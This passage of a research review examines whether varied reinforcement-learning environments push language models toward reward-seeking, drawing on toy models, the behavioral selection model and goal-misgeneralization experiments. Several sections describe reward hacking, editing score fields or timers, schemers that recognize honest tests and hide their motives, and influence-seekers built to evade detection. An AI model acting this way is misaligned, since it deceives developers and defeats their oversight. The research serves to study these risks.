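According to the post, whether diversity helps depends on how well skill at reward-seeking transfers between environments. If it transfers especially well, adding environments usually favors reward-seeking eventually, even if reward-seeking had no advantage in any single environment. In the example where both skills start out equal, 100 environments could replace the hundredfold difference in learnability. If the skill transfers only about as well as the habit does, adding environments helps only where reward-seeking already does better or is very quick to learn.

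### Environments that differ

In the last version, *Physics of RL* gives each environment its own random starting values and learnabilities. It also places the environments in an abstract space, and transfer between two environments falls as the distance between them grows. Two software tasks might be close together and far from a negotiation. Transfer can extend over longer distances for some quantities than for others.

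An AI coding model wrote the code for the simulations, which covered 1 to 10,000 environments and three arrangements of the points. Two arrangements used four dimensions, one of them with more outlying environments, and the third used 100 dimensions. For each initial share of reward-seeking attempts, the author recorded the smallest number of environments at which the average share after training passed a set threshold, and repeated this with many random draws.

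Critical diversity again rose as the initial share fell, with similar slopes in all three arrangements. Only the slopes are informative, because the author rescaled the distances in each arrangement to keep the numbers manageable. A critical diversity of 500 in these simulations would therefore not mean that a company should start worrying about reward-seeking when it reaches 500 environments.

The post concludes that reward-seeking rises with diversity if it does better on average and transfers no worse than local skill. This requirement is weaker than the one for identical environments, where equal transfer would speed everything up equally and leave the outcome unchanged. Variation among environments probably explains the difference. Suppose 99 environments start with a reward-seeking share of 0.01% and one starts with 10%, perhaps because its task description mentions a scoring script.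 If the skill gaps are equal, that one environment strengthens reward-seeking about nine times as much as the other 99 combined. A larger collection is more likely to include such an environment, and reward-seeking can spread from it to the others.

If this is right, the number of environments could matter less than whether a few of them make the grader unusually easy to notice. A developer might then reduce the risk by fixing those few, without making training less varied overall.

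### Separate skills and free reasoning

The toy model assumes that gaining ordinary skill at a task doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts at it. The author calls this unrealistic. For example, a model that has worked out that a grader runs hidden tests must still write code that passes them. In a footnote, the author suggests a better version, in which ordinary skill also raises the reward of reward-seeking attempts but not the reverse, and notes that this would make reward-seeking more likely to win.

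Another commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because the toy model also has no penalty for reasoning about reward. If reward-seeking is "parasitic" on local skill, a model might do better to put the same effort into local skill. But the commenter added that such penalties would help reward-seeking if it generalized very well and local skills didn't. Learning a separate skill for every environment would then be wasteful, and training should arrive at reward-seeking however rare it was initially.

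A calculation shows how the two assumptions interact. Suppose thinking about the grader recovers half of the reward that local skill would miss, but the extra reasoning loses 0.05 through time and distraction. The skill gap is then

a − b = 0.5 × (1 − b) − 0.05

At a local skill of 0.2 the gap is 0.35, so reward-seeking spreads. At 0.9 the gap is zero, and above that reward-seeking declines. Without the penalty, the gap would stay positive and reward-seeking would keep spreading until local skill was perfect. A small penalty can therefore reverse the long-run result if local skill keeps improving. The penalty matters much less when the skills are separate. In the earlier example with an initial share of 1%, subtracting 0.05 from every reward-seeking attempt raises the critical diversity only from 27 environments to 32.

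Reward-seeking should thus do best on tasks the model hasn't mastered. Developers who constantly replace easy tasks with harder ones may maintain the gap for longer than they would with a fixed set of tasks. However, the author tried a sequence of increasingly difficult environments and found broadly the same results as with training on all of them at once.

In the comments on the toy model, a commenter described an AI trained to make someone healthier, with reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The AI might seize control of its own reward signal, force the person to exercise, or suggest and encourage sensible routines. The author replied that even an AI that did the last of these could be a reward-seeker, if it chose that behavior by reasoning about what a good grader would reward. Critical diversity therefore marks the point at which reasoning about the grader becomes habitual, not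 the point at which training becomes dangerous. The consequences depend on what goals the model attributes to the grader.

### How the starting point can decide the outcome

Because N and p₀ are interchangeable in the main example, making reward-seeking ten times rarer before reinforcement learning begins would offset a tenfold increase in the number of environments. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines this starting point more closely. It describes an AI model that repeatedly chooses among three actions with fixed rewards. An update changes each action's score, which determines how likely the AI model is to choose it, by

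(probability of the action) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose two actions both earn 1, and the AI model initially chooses one 20% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Its other attempts earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.3. Both actions earn 0.7 more than the average, so the more common one gets a push of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and the less common one gets 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The more common action pulls further ahead although it is no better, and Geodesic proves that the ratio between them keeps growing as long as training follows this rule exactly.

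Real training estimates the update from a limited sample of attempts, so chance affects the result. Geodesic also ran simulations that began with both successful actions equally likely. Separate runs came to favor different actions, depending on which happened to come up in the first few samples. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced the variation between runs.

The same applies to motives as to actions. In another version, an AI model can complete a task for good or bad reasons, and both succeed equally often in training. Geodesic compared runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives. Their success rates during training were indistinguishable, but only the run that began with mostly good motives behaved well in new situations. If reward-seeking and some other motive earn exactly the same reward everywhere, adding environments will not make training favor either one, and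 the initial mixture can determine which dominates.

When cheating earns more than honest work, starting with little cheating may only delay its takeover. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, while a cheat always works. If cheating starts out rare, the model learns the honest solution first. For example, if the model tries the honest solution 30% of the time, cheats 1% of the time and fails the other 69%, training pushes 22 times as hard toward the honest solution as toward cheating. But once those failures have disappeared, only more cheating can raise the reward further. At 99% honest attempts and 1% cheating, training makes the model cheat more and try the honest solution less. In this setup, cheating always takes over with enough training.

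A slow start can do more lasting harm to reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* than in Geodesic's example, because the competing strategy keeps improving. Honest attempts in Geodesic's example never earn more than 0.8, so cheating keeps its advantage even if the model is slow to learn it. In *Physics of RL*, local skill can reach 1, at which point reward-seeking has no advantage. Whether a favorable starting point protects a model permanently may therefore depend on whether the model can learn to earn full reward honestly. Graders that reject correct work or accept wrong answers would always leave reward-seeking a way to earn more, and more training would then make the starting point less important.

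Geodesic models only one task and lists training on several tasks as future work, so it doesn't test critical diversity. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) does provide some experimental evidence on starting points. In it, language models learned from example decisions in which a familiar tool, a key, usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When the switch appeared in one of every 23 examples, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch, and closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning reinforced the familiar choice and did worse than no training at all.

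That looks like a threshold in the initial probability. Learning also transferred between rules in one run. The model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. How often a model had tried the hammer at a particular decision barely predicted whether that decision improved. A much better predictor was whether switching had increased sharply across the run as a whole.

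This supports the idea that a habit can spread to places where it wasn't rewarded. It gives much less support to the assumption that everything *except* reward-seeking stays local, since using a hammer isn't reward-seeking and transferred very well.

If the habit never appears in any attempt, training can't spread it and critical diversity is infinite, as in the simulation by Soubki and colleagues. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives, since a reward function can evaluate only the motives the model explores.

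The toy model is hard to refute with a single finding because its predictions depend on its starting values. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions from one training run of o3 sided more with the grader, but vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model. The toy model can fit both results unless someone measures the initial share, skill gap and transfer beforehand. MATS's project description, *Apollo Research*, proposes toy settings in which researchers control how useful reward-seeking reasoning is.

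### Measured changes and predicted ones

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about those pressures have so far been mostly verbal. For example, one person expects diverse training to favor reward-seeking, while another expects it to favor general competence. The framework is meant to let researchers compare such arguments quantitatively and then design training changes that address the cause of a bad trait.

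Apollo Research reports that the researchers verified the framework empirically on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models. This makes it better grounded than *Physics of RL*, whose author warns against taking its details too seriously until they are tested on real language models. But a framework can correctly account for how a trait changed during training without predicting which trait more varied training would produce.

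The framework also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model does not hold computing power fixed. Each added environment brings its own training, so 100 environments get 100 times as much training in total as one. A company with a fixed budget would instead have to divide it among the environments.

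If the training budget in the earlier example is fixed, each of N environments gets 1/N of the training. Local skill then improves more slowly in each environment, but reward-seeking still benefits from all of the training because it transfers fully. The critical diversity stays the same if training lasts long enough, which may be a very long time. In the toy model's units of time, local skill in a single environment takes about 13 units to rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Reward-seeking that starts at 1% of attempts takes at least 180 units to reach half of them, however many environments there are, and if it starts at 0.1%, it takes almost 1,700.

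With a budget of 100 units, reward-seeking that starts at 1% would still be at about 1% after training in one environment and would reach about 2.4% with an unlimited number of environments. Diversity would favor reward-seeking, as the framework predicts, but reward-seeking would still be rare. A real training run could therefore show the predicted effect and still be far below critical diversity.

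## Is reward the only thing that stays constant across environments?

Varied training favors patterns of thought that work in every environment, and a comment on *Physics of RL* mentions reward-seeking as only one example. Claim 3, that pursuit of the true target replaces the proxies, therefore needs a further reason why training would favor reward-seeking over the other general patterns.

### What the environments share

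The scoring rule in language model training differs from task to task. It may be a test suite, a stored answer or a rubric (a list of points that a good answer should cover). In every task, some process turns the output into a number. To treat high reward as a single goal, a model needs the general idea that something will grade its work, plus a separate guess about each grader.

Other motives also apply in nearly every environment:

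| Motive | What would separate it from reward |
|---|---|
| Satisfy whatever grades the output | Nothing during training, if the model judges the grader correctly |
| Do what the prompt asks | A grader that gives more reward for ignoring the instructions |
| Do what the developers intended | A grader that makes mistakes |
| Work carefully and get things right | A grader that accepts careless work and penalizes the extra time |
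| Keep influence over the model that the company releases | A task that offers high reward for behavior that would prevent release |
| Keep to a familiar format | Tasks with a different format |

The prompt has an advantage over the grader because the model can read the prompt. A model that follows instructions doesn't have to guess who or what will score the result. General skills such as arithmetic also apply in almost every environment, but they aren't goals, and a model can use them to act on any of the motives in the table.

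Developers can deliberately add to the list of things that stay constant. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a set of realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The intended trait stays the same in such a training set while the subject varies. The researchers wanted to know whether this training would improve a model's behavior in situations it wasn't trained on.

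### What variation can separate

Suppose a model has learned to write long answers because human raters like them. A math grader that checks only the final number gives no extra reward for length, and a rubric may penalize padding. These environments show that length is only a proxy for reward, but the model may still write long answers just for human raters.

No such environment exists for the intended goal if every grader rewards exactly what the developers intended. A model that wants to fix the bug and a model that wants a high score then submit the same work and get the same reward in each environment, so their average rewards are also equal over any number of environments. If thinking about the grader takes time, the model with the intended goal does slightly better.

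Some motives earn the same reward in every environment because every grader has the same blind spot. The AI researcher Steve Byrnes calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on visible behavior, and argues in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* that almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models is of this kind. Such a reward can penalize a lie only if the grader detects it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), he compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model of what the other person believes, so he doubts that the honest rule is simpler. He expects a system to learn "don't get caught" first, because it is more directly connected to the other person's annoyance. To separate the two rules, developers would need an environment where the grader can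 detect lies that the model expects to get away with. Adding subjects or languages wouldn't be enough.

### When the grader makes mistakes

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues define a weaker requirement than a grader that never errs. They call a substitute reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the reward the developers care about. They show that a substitute reward that leaves out some considerations or ignores fine distinctions between similar outcomes usually fails to meet this condition.

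Errors give reward-seeking an advantage over the intended goal. As an invented example, suppose that in 4% of episodes the grader rewards a wrong answer and gives nothing for the right one. A model with the intended goal earns 0.96 on average. A reward-seeker that spots half of these errors earns 0.98, or 0.97 after losing 0.01 to the extra reasoning. In general, its advantage is

(share of episodes with an error) × (share of errors it spots) − (loss from extra reasoning)

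Adding a thousand environments with the same error rate leaves this average advantage unchanged. If an equal number with perfect graders is added instead, the error rate halves to 2% and the advantage disappears. So more diverse training could make reward-seeking more or less competitive with the intended goal, depending on how accurate the new graders are.

The variety of the errors matters too. If the only error is a test that expects dates in the wrong format, a model can keep the intended goal and learn one exception for dates, without thinking about graders in general. If every environment has a different error, the model needs an exception for each, and a general habit of working out what the grader will accept becomes more useful. So a thousand varied tasks with one recurring error may favor reward-seeking less than fifty tasks with fifty different errors.

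Training can strengthen such exceptions without a visible drop in performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, including overstating their confidence in their answers and altering a score field they could access. In some cases, the usual measure of performance stayed level or rose while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training. But these results don't show whether the models had acquired a general interest in graders or several separate tricks.

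A grader's mistake can also change a model's beliefs without changing its goals. A model that tries to serve its developers may lose reward for refusing to write a special case for a faulty test. Training could then give it the goal of passing the test by any means, or it could lead it to believe that the developers prefer the special case. The two resulting models would behave alike until someone convinced them that the developers disliked special cases, at which point the one still trying to serve its developers should stop writing them.

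Developers can use the same ambiguity to protect the intended goal. Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions to match what the grader rewards. If the prompt permits writing special cases to pass faulty tests, a model can earn the reward while still following instructions. This removes one of the environments that would have separated following the prompt from pursuing reward.

### The behavioral selection model

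*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a systematic way to ask which motives would do well in training. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern spreads if the behavior it causes leads training to give it more influence. Some patterns are motivations, which push the AI toward actions it believes will bring about a particular result.

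Their method uses a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a company trains a coding agent, and its reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model, which is a model trained to judge outputs. The main chain runs as follows:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence on the released AI → long-term results

A motive can aim at any point on this graph. We can estimate how well it would do in training by asking whether a competent AI with that motive would also increase its own influence on the released AI. An AI that only wants to pass *correct* tests does fairly well, but loses reward on faulty tests and on the reward model's score.

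Training can strengthen a motive even if what the AI wants doesn't cause selection, but this depends on what the AI is able to do. Suppose the company copies each reward into a log file, and an AI wants the number in the log to be high. If it can't edit the file, it does best by passing tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward. If it learns to edit the file directly, the number goes up but training no longer strengthens the motive.

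Mallen and Shlegeris identify three families of motives that can fit this training process equally well.

**Fitness-seekers** want influence on the released AI, or something that closely causes that influence. A reward-seeker is a fitness-seeker because reward is the only route to influence in the simple graph.

**Schemers** want something that would result from having that influence. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run may seek reward during training so that it can pursue paperclips after release. It might seek power in another way if it found a better one.

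**Kludges** combine several motives that together produce high reward. A gated bundle is one kind of kludge, but some kludges include motives that are always active and affect behavior only when an opportunity arises. For example, an AI may always want to pass faulty tests, though most tasks contain none. The parts of a kludge can be habits or rules, such as "close every bracket", as well as goals.

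A kludge also needs to weight its parts correctly. Suppose one program passes 8 tests and gets 3 from the reward model, for a total of 11, while another passes 6 tests and gets 4.5, for a total of 10.5. An AI that cares about both but gives the reward model's score twice its proper weight values the programs at 14 and 15, so it chooses the worse one. If the proper weights vary between environments, no fixed weights work in all of them. The AI must learn when to change the weights, or learn to think about the total.

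The number of *scoring rules* therefore matters. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers will use only a handful of kinds of reward function. In that case, one motive for each kind could be enough, however many environments there were.

If the grader is flawed, the intended goal belongs to none of the three families, because some other motive could earn more reward, but training could still produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris note that training rarely produces the behavior that earns the most reward, and that many current models probably finish training without ever trying certain kinds of reward hacking that would have earned more. A model could also learn the intended goal with a few unintended exceptions that earn most of the missing reward.

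### What would decide among the families

If several motives earn the same reward, something other than reward has to determine which one a model acquires. Mallen and Shlegeris call these other influences implicit priors, by analogy with the starting probabilities that evidence adjusts in Bayesian reasoning. The last column below applies their considerations to environmental diversity.

| Consideration | What it favors | Would more diversity strengthen it? |
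|---|---|---|
| One goal for all contexts may take fewer parameters to store | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges | Yes, if a kludge would need more parts |
| A great many long-term goals lead to scheming | Schemers | No |
| Less reasoning is faster | Kludges over fitness-seekers, and fitness-seekers over schemers | No |
| Unused reasoning may fade | Fitness-seekers over schemers | No, if reward is always the schemer's best route |
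| Training starts from a model that has learned from human text | Motives already common in that model, perhaps including the intended goal | Not directly |

Some of these considerations are disputed. One commenter argued that counting possible goals proves nothing unless one knows how likely a neural network is to learn each one, since a million unlikely goals could together be less likely than a single likely one. Another pointed out that if slow reasoning lowers the reward, speed is a selection pressure rather than a prior. Mallen replied that this is true of a penalty for long answers, but that a network's depth also limits how many steps it can perform in sequence, regardless of the reward.

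A schemer has to reason that reward is only a means to its real goal. If reward is always the best means during training, this step never affects its behavior, so the reasoning could fade and leave a reward-seeker. This is a reason to expect reward-seeking instead of scheming, but it would apply even in a single environment.

The motives a model starts with could be decisive. Geodesic found that when two motives earn equal reward, the one that is more common at first has an advantage. A model that begins reinforcement learning with a strong tendency to follow instructions might therefore keep that tendency rather than shift to reward-seeking, as long as both earn the same reward.

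Companies also test models before release, which adds another stage of selection. A developer can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, which credibly offers the AI high reward for harmful or useless behavior. A pure reward-seeker should accept even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it. Once such tests influence which model a company releases, reward no longer fully explains selection. The tests may favor a model that pursues the intended goal, but they could also favor a schemer that recognizes the test and declines the offer.

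Diversity mostly affects whether training favors kludges or motives that apply everywhere. It has little effect on which of those general motives would win. The behavioral selection model also omits an important possibility, which a commenter raised and Mallen later acknowledged. An AI may reflect on its motives and change them, which could move its goals away from anything that training selected.

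### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

In *Fitness-Seekers*, written for Redwood Research, Mallen takes a closer look at the first family. The usual reward-seeker wants high reward for the current episode, but training may not select for exactly that. In basic versions of reinforcement learning, the update to an action depends on its return, which is the sum of the rewards that come after it, usually with less weight on later ones:

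Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action then has the same return, so an AI that pursues only the return on its current action behaves just like one that pursues the return on the whole episode. If developers score individual steps, the two AIs can behave differently. The first might make the current step look good even if that makes the final result worse.

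Another kind of fitness-seeker wants influence on the released AI, whether or not that influence comes through reward. It would refuse the offer in an honest test to avoid revealing itself. Ordinary training tasks wouldn't distinguish it from a reward-seeker, because reward brings influence in all of them. If developers respond to failed honest tests by selecting against reward-seekers, they may end up with influence-seekers that are harder to detect.

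What training selects for also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those that score above the group's average. An attempt that sabotaged the others would gain from their low scores, so selection would favor high *relative* reward. Other algorithms limit how far one update can change an action's probability. Beyond that limit, extra reward has no effect, so an AI that took large risks for an exceptionally high reward would lose influence on average. Reward is therefore only approximately the true target of training, which is closer to influence over the next version of the weights.

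This weakens claim 3 even if its broad prediction is right. Diverse training could replace local proxies with a general motive close to selection, but that motive might not be reward-seeking in the usual sense. It might also be unstable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that seeking reward may stop making sense to a model after release, which could prompt it to reflect and adopt a more ambitious goal. If one copy did this, it could pass the goal to others through shared memory or further training.

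### Turner's case against reward-seeking

Alex Turner, who comments online as TurnTrout, gave the best-known argument that reinforcement learning needn't produce reward-seekers. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. This standard is stricter than that of Højmark and colleagues, whose reward-seekers may want reward only as a means to something else.

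Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the impression that the robot must enjoy it. Later, the robot learns what the button does and could press it itself, but no earlier press has strengthened a habit of acting for the sake of the button. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses the button instead of picking up trash.

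Selection for reward doesn't show that an agent will learn to seek reward, because the same process selects for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. Turner asks why training should strengthen an agent's early thoughts about reward but not its early thoughts about the blue wall of the training room.

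Trainers can change the colors of the wall and the goal so that pursuing a particular color stops earning reward. They can't do the same to a motive to get reward, because no change to the environment can separate reward from itself. But reaching the goal also still earns reward after these changes. Turner allowed that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, but pointed out that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

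A commenter replied that real graders do separate reward from task completion. Unless the two match perfectly, an AI that understands its situation can earn slightly more reward by choosing whatever it expects the grader to reward. Small opportunities to do this would come up all the time, so the AI wouldn't need to find anything as unusual as a reward button. This is probably the most serious objection to Turner's argument, and it depends on grading errors being common and predictable enough to make the extra reasoning worthwhile.

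Turner and another commenter disagreed about whether an agent could protect its existing values. In the example, an agent has learned to like raspberries, which earn a reward of 1, and then finds out about a blueberry worth 100 in a maze. Turner argued that the agent might avoid the maze because it foresees that the blueberry would change what it likes. The commenter thought that an agent capable of this prediction would also predict the larger reward and go for it. Who is right depends on whether the agent chooses plans by their predicted reward, in which case it will take the blueberry, or by what it has learned to like, in which case it may not.

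The length of training also matters. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers a hypothetical brain-like AI with separate systems for learning facts and updating desires. Each update makes the AI's desires match the reward function more closely, including the function's errors. If human approval counts as reward, the AI might eventually want to force people to approve. So Turner may be right about the early drives, and continued updates could still bring them steadily closer to a reward-seeker's. The AI could prevent this by avoiding certain experiences, just as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't become addicted. Current language models don't separate beliefs from desires as clearly, so the argument applies less directly to them.

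Turner has since withdrawn one part of the original case, which assumed that an agent would acquire other values before it learned what reward was, as children do. But language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

In *2025-era “reward hacking” does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, from trying to influence the reward signal itself. A reader countered with the example of an AI that was asked to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. This looks like tampering with a measurement, but the instructions mentioned running time, so the AI may have been following them too literally without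 caring about reward.

### Observing reward and being changed by it

The AI could find and alter the timer. A language model usually can't see the reward itself, but some other agents receive theirs as an input while they are still acting. These agents can observe reward in every environment and learn during a task which actions increase it.

A language model has to infer what will earn reward from clues such as a test file, the wording of a task or its general knowledge of how companies train AI. Its belief about the grader is therefore a proxy for reward, and the cue validity of this proxy varies between environments. A model might predict the results of a visible test suite almost perfectly but often misjudge a human rater. So although reward stays constant for the training algorithm, a reward-seeking model has to rely on a less consistent proxy.

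A visible score can make this worse or better. If training uses the running score that a task displays, the model has an excellent guide to reward. If training calculates the reward separately, an interest in the displayed score is just another local proxy, like an interest in the log file. Environments that display no score, or a misleading one, would show that it is only a proxy.

The question of whether reward is a signal or a goal also arises for natural agents. De Font Reaulx describes two opposing requirements for whatever plays the role of reward in people. It should be simple enough to match innate signals that drive learning, and it should be what a person is trying to achieve. Sweetness meets the first requirement well, but few people would call it one of their aims in life. For language models, the number that changes the weights clearly meets the first, and the hypothesis predicts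 that diverse training will make it meet the second.

Models can reason about being graded or tested. OpenAI reports that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some alignment tests. But such reasoning can be hard to interpret. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to almost any mention of reward with long speculation about what the environment was "really about". It considered so many layers of what its developers might want it to think that nearly any reading of its motives was possible, including that it wanted reward only as a means to something else.

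After release, there may be no grader. Redwood Research distinguishes two kinds of reward-seekers. One kind always acts on the chance that it is still in training, so it would keep looking for a grader however unlikely one seemed. The other seeks reward less when it believes training is over, so other motives would have more influence, including any intended goals that survived training. Training does little to favor one kind over the other unless it includes situations that the model mistakes for ordinary use.

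## What happened when researchers varied the training environments of small agents?

Researchers can control small simulated worlds in ways they can't control language model training. They can decide which levels a proxy works in, train an agent there, and then test it in new levels where the proxy and the rewarded object are far apart. Where the agent goes shows which of the two it learned to pursue.

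### The coin and the cheese

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the first experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right next to a wall, and learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

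An agent that always runs right will hit many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper that repeated the experiment, found that its trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in about 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better just because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. An earlier version of their paper, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), lists the shares as 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%. Agents trained with a 2% share ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as agents trained with a 0% share, and larger shares reduced this further.

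If an agent that always runs right misses 41% of randomly placed coins, and only 2% of training levels have such coins, it loses about 0.8% of the available reward. Training removed most of the proxy behavior even though the gain was so small, presumably because going for a visible coin is also fairly easy to learn.

The 100,000 levels in the original training set differed in their layouts and obstacles, but running right worked in all of them. Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed". They also argue that goal misgeneralization requires varied levels. An agent trained with too little variety memorizes sequences of moves, so in a new level it fails rather than skillfully pursuing the wrong goal.

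In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner regardless of where the cheese was. The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner and enlarged the region in successive experiments. To their surprise, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

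In CoinRun, a similar kind of variation removed the proxy. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the cheese's position near its usual corner left much of the mouse's proxy in place, possibly because a mouse can combine the two rules by heading for the corner first and looking for cheese once it gets there.

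A third game, Keys and Chests, is closer to the human case because its proxy, collecting keys, is a useful step toward the target. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the on-screen display of its own inventory. Someone who keeps eating sugar despite having plenty of stored fat is making a similar mistake.

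Training gave the CoinRun agent two different proxies, so "run right" does not fully describe what it learned. One part of its network chose actions, and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the two parts had shared a goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall, but it went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

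When varied training replaced the proxy goal in these experiments, the new goal was the intended object, the coin or the cheese. None of the experiments could have shown reward itself replacing the proxy. The agents had no memory and received only the image on the screen, so they had no access to their reward. The coin also earned reward in every level, so the experiments could not distinguish agents that pursued coins from agents that pursued reward.

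### How rare can the revealing levels be?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how many levels need to separate a proxy from the target. They call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still fall well short of the best possible reward. In a non-distinguishing level, every perfect way of pursuing the proxy also earns the best possible reward. For the proxy "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and a maze with cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

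Suppose that the most an agent can earn in any level is 1, and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each of these, so

average loss from pursuing the proxy ≤ α

Real training finds only an approximately optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. They don't prove that it *will* stop there, since that depends on which policies the network learns easily.

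The total number of levels doesn't appear in the bound. Ten distinguishing levels out of 1,000 and 1,000 out of 100,000 both give a loss of at most 0.01. Adding levels can even protect a proxy. If 100 of 1,000 levels are distinguishing, adding 9,000 levels in which the proxy works reduces their share from 10% to 1%.

To find out where training fails in practice, the researchers built three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared these with training sets that had no distinguishing levels or nothing else. Ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mixture, had a threshold in each world:

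| World | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish, which usually holds the cheese | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below the threshold, agents did well in levels that didn't distinguish the proxy from the target and pursued the proxy in the others. Much longer training slightly lowered the threshold for Cheese on a Dish. The threshold differed tenfold between the worlds, which suggests that no single percentage will apply across tasks. The 2% that had a large effect in CoinRun would probably have been too little for Cheese in the Corner.

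### Choosing levels by regret

A developer may not know which proxies an agent is learning, and so can't deliberately add the levels where they fail. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding those levels through regret:

regret = the best possible reward in a level − the reward the agent gets there

A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. The agent trains on those levels, which reduces its regret, and the adversary then looks for new ones.

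In theory, this prevents goal misgeneralization in any level the adversary can choose. An agent that sees the whole level could act perfectly in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum, its regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of those levels it meets after training. Ordinary training guarantees only a small *average* loss, so the loss in rare levels can still be large.

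The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. One stores and replays high-regret levels, and the other also makes small random edits to them. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10%. The strongest combination was the editing adversary with exact knowledge of the best possible reward. It worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

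When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to find, because the edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that did, the method could succeed even with such a mixture, because the adversary could create the variety that the designers had left out.

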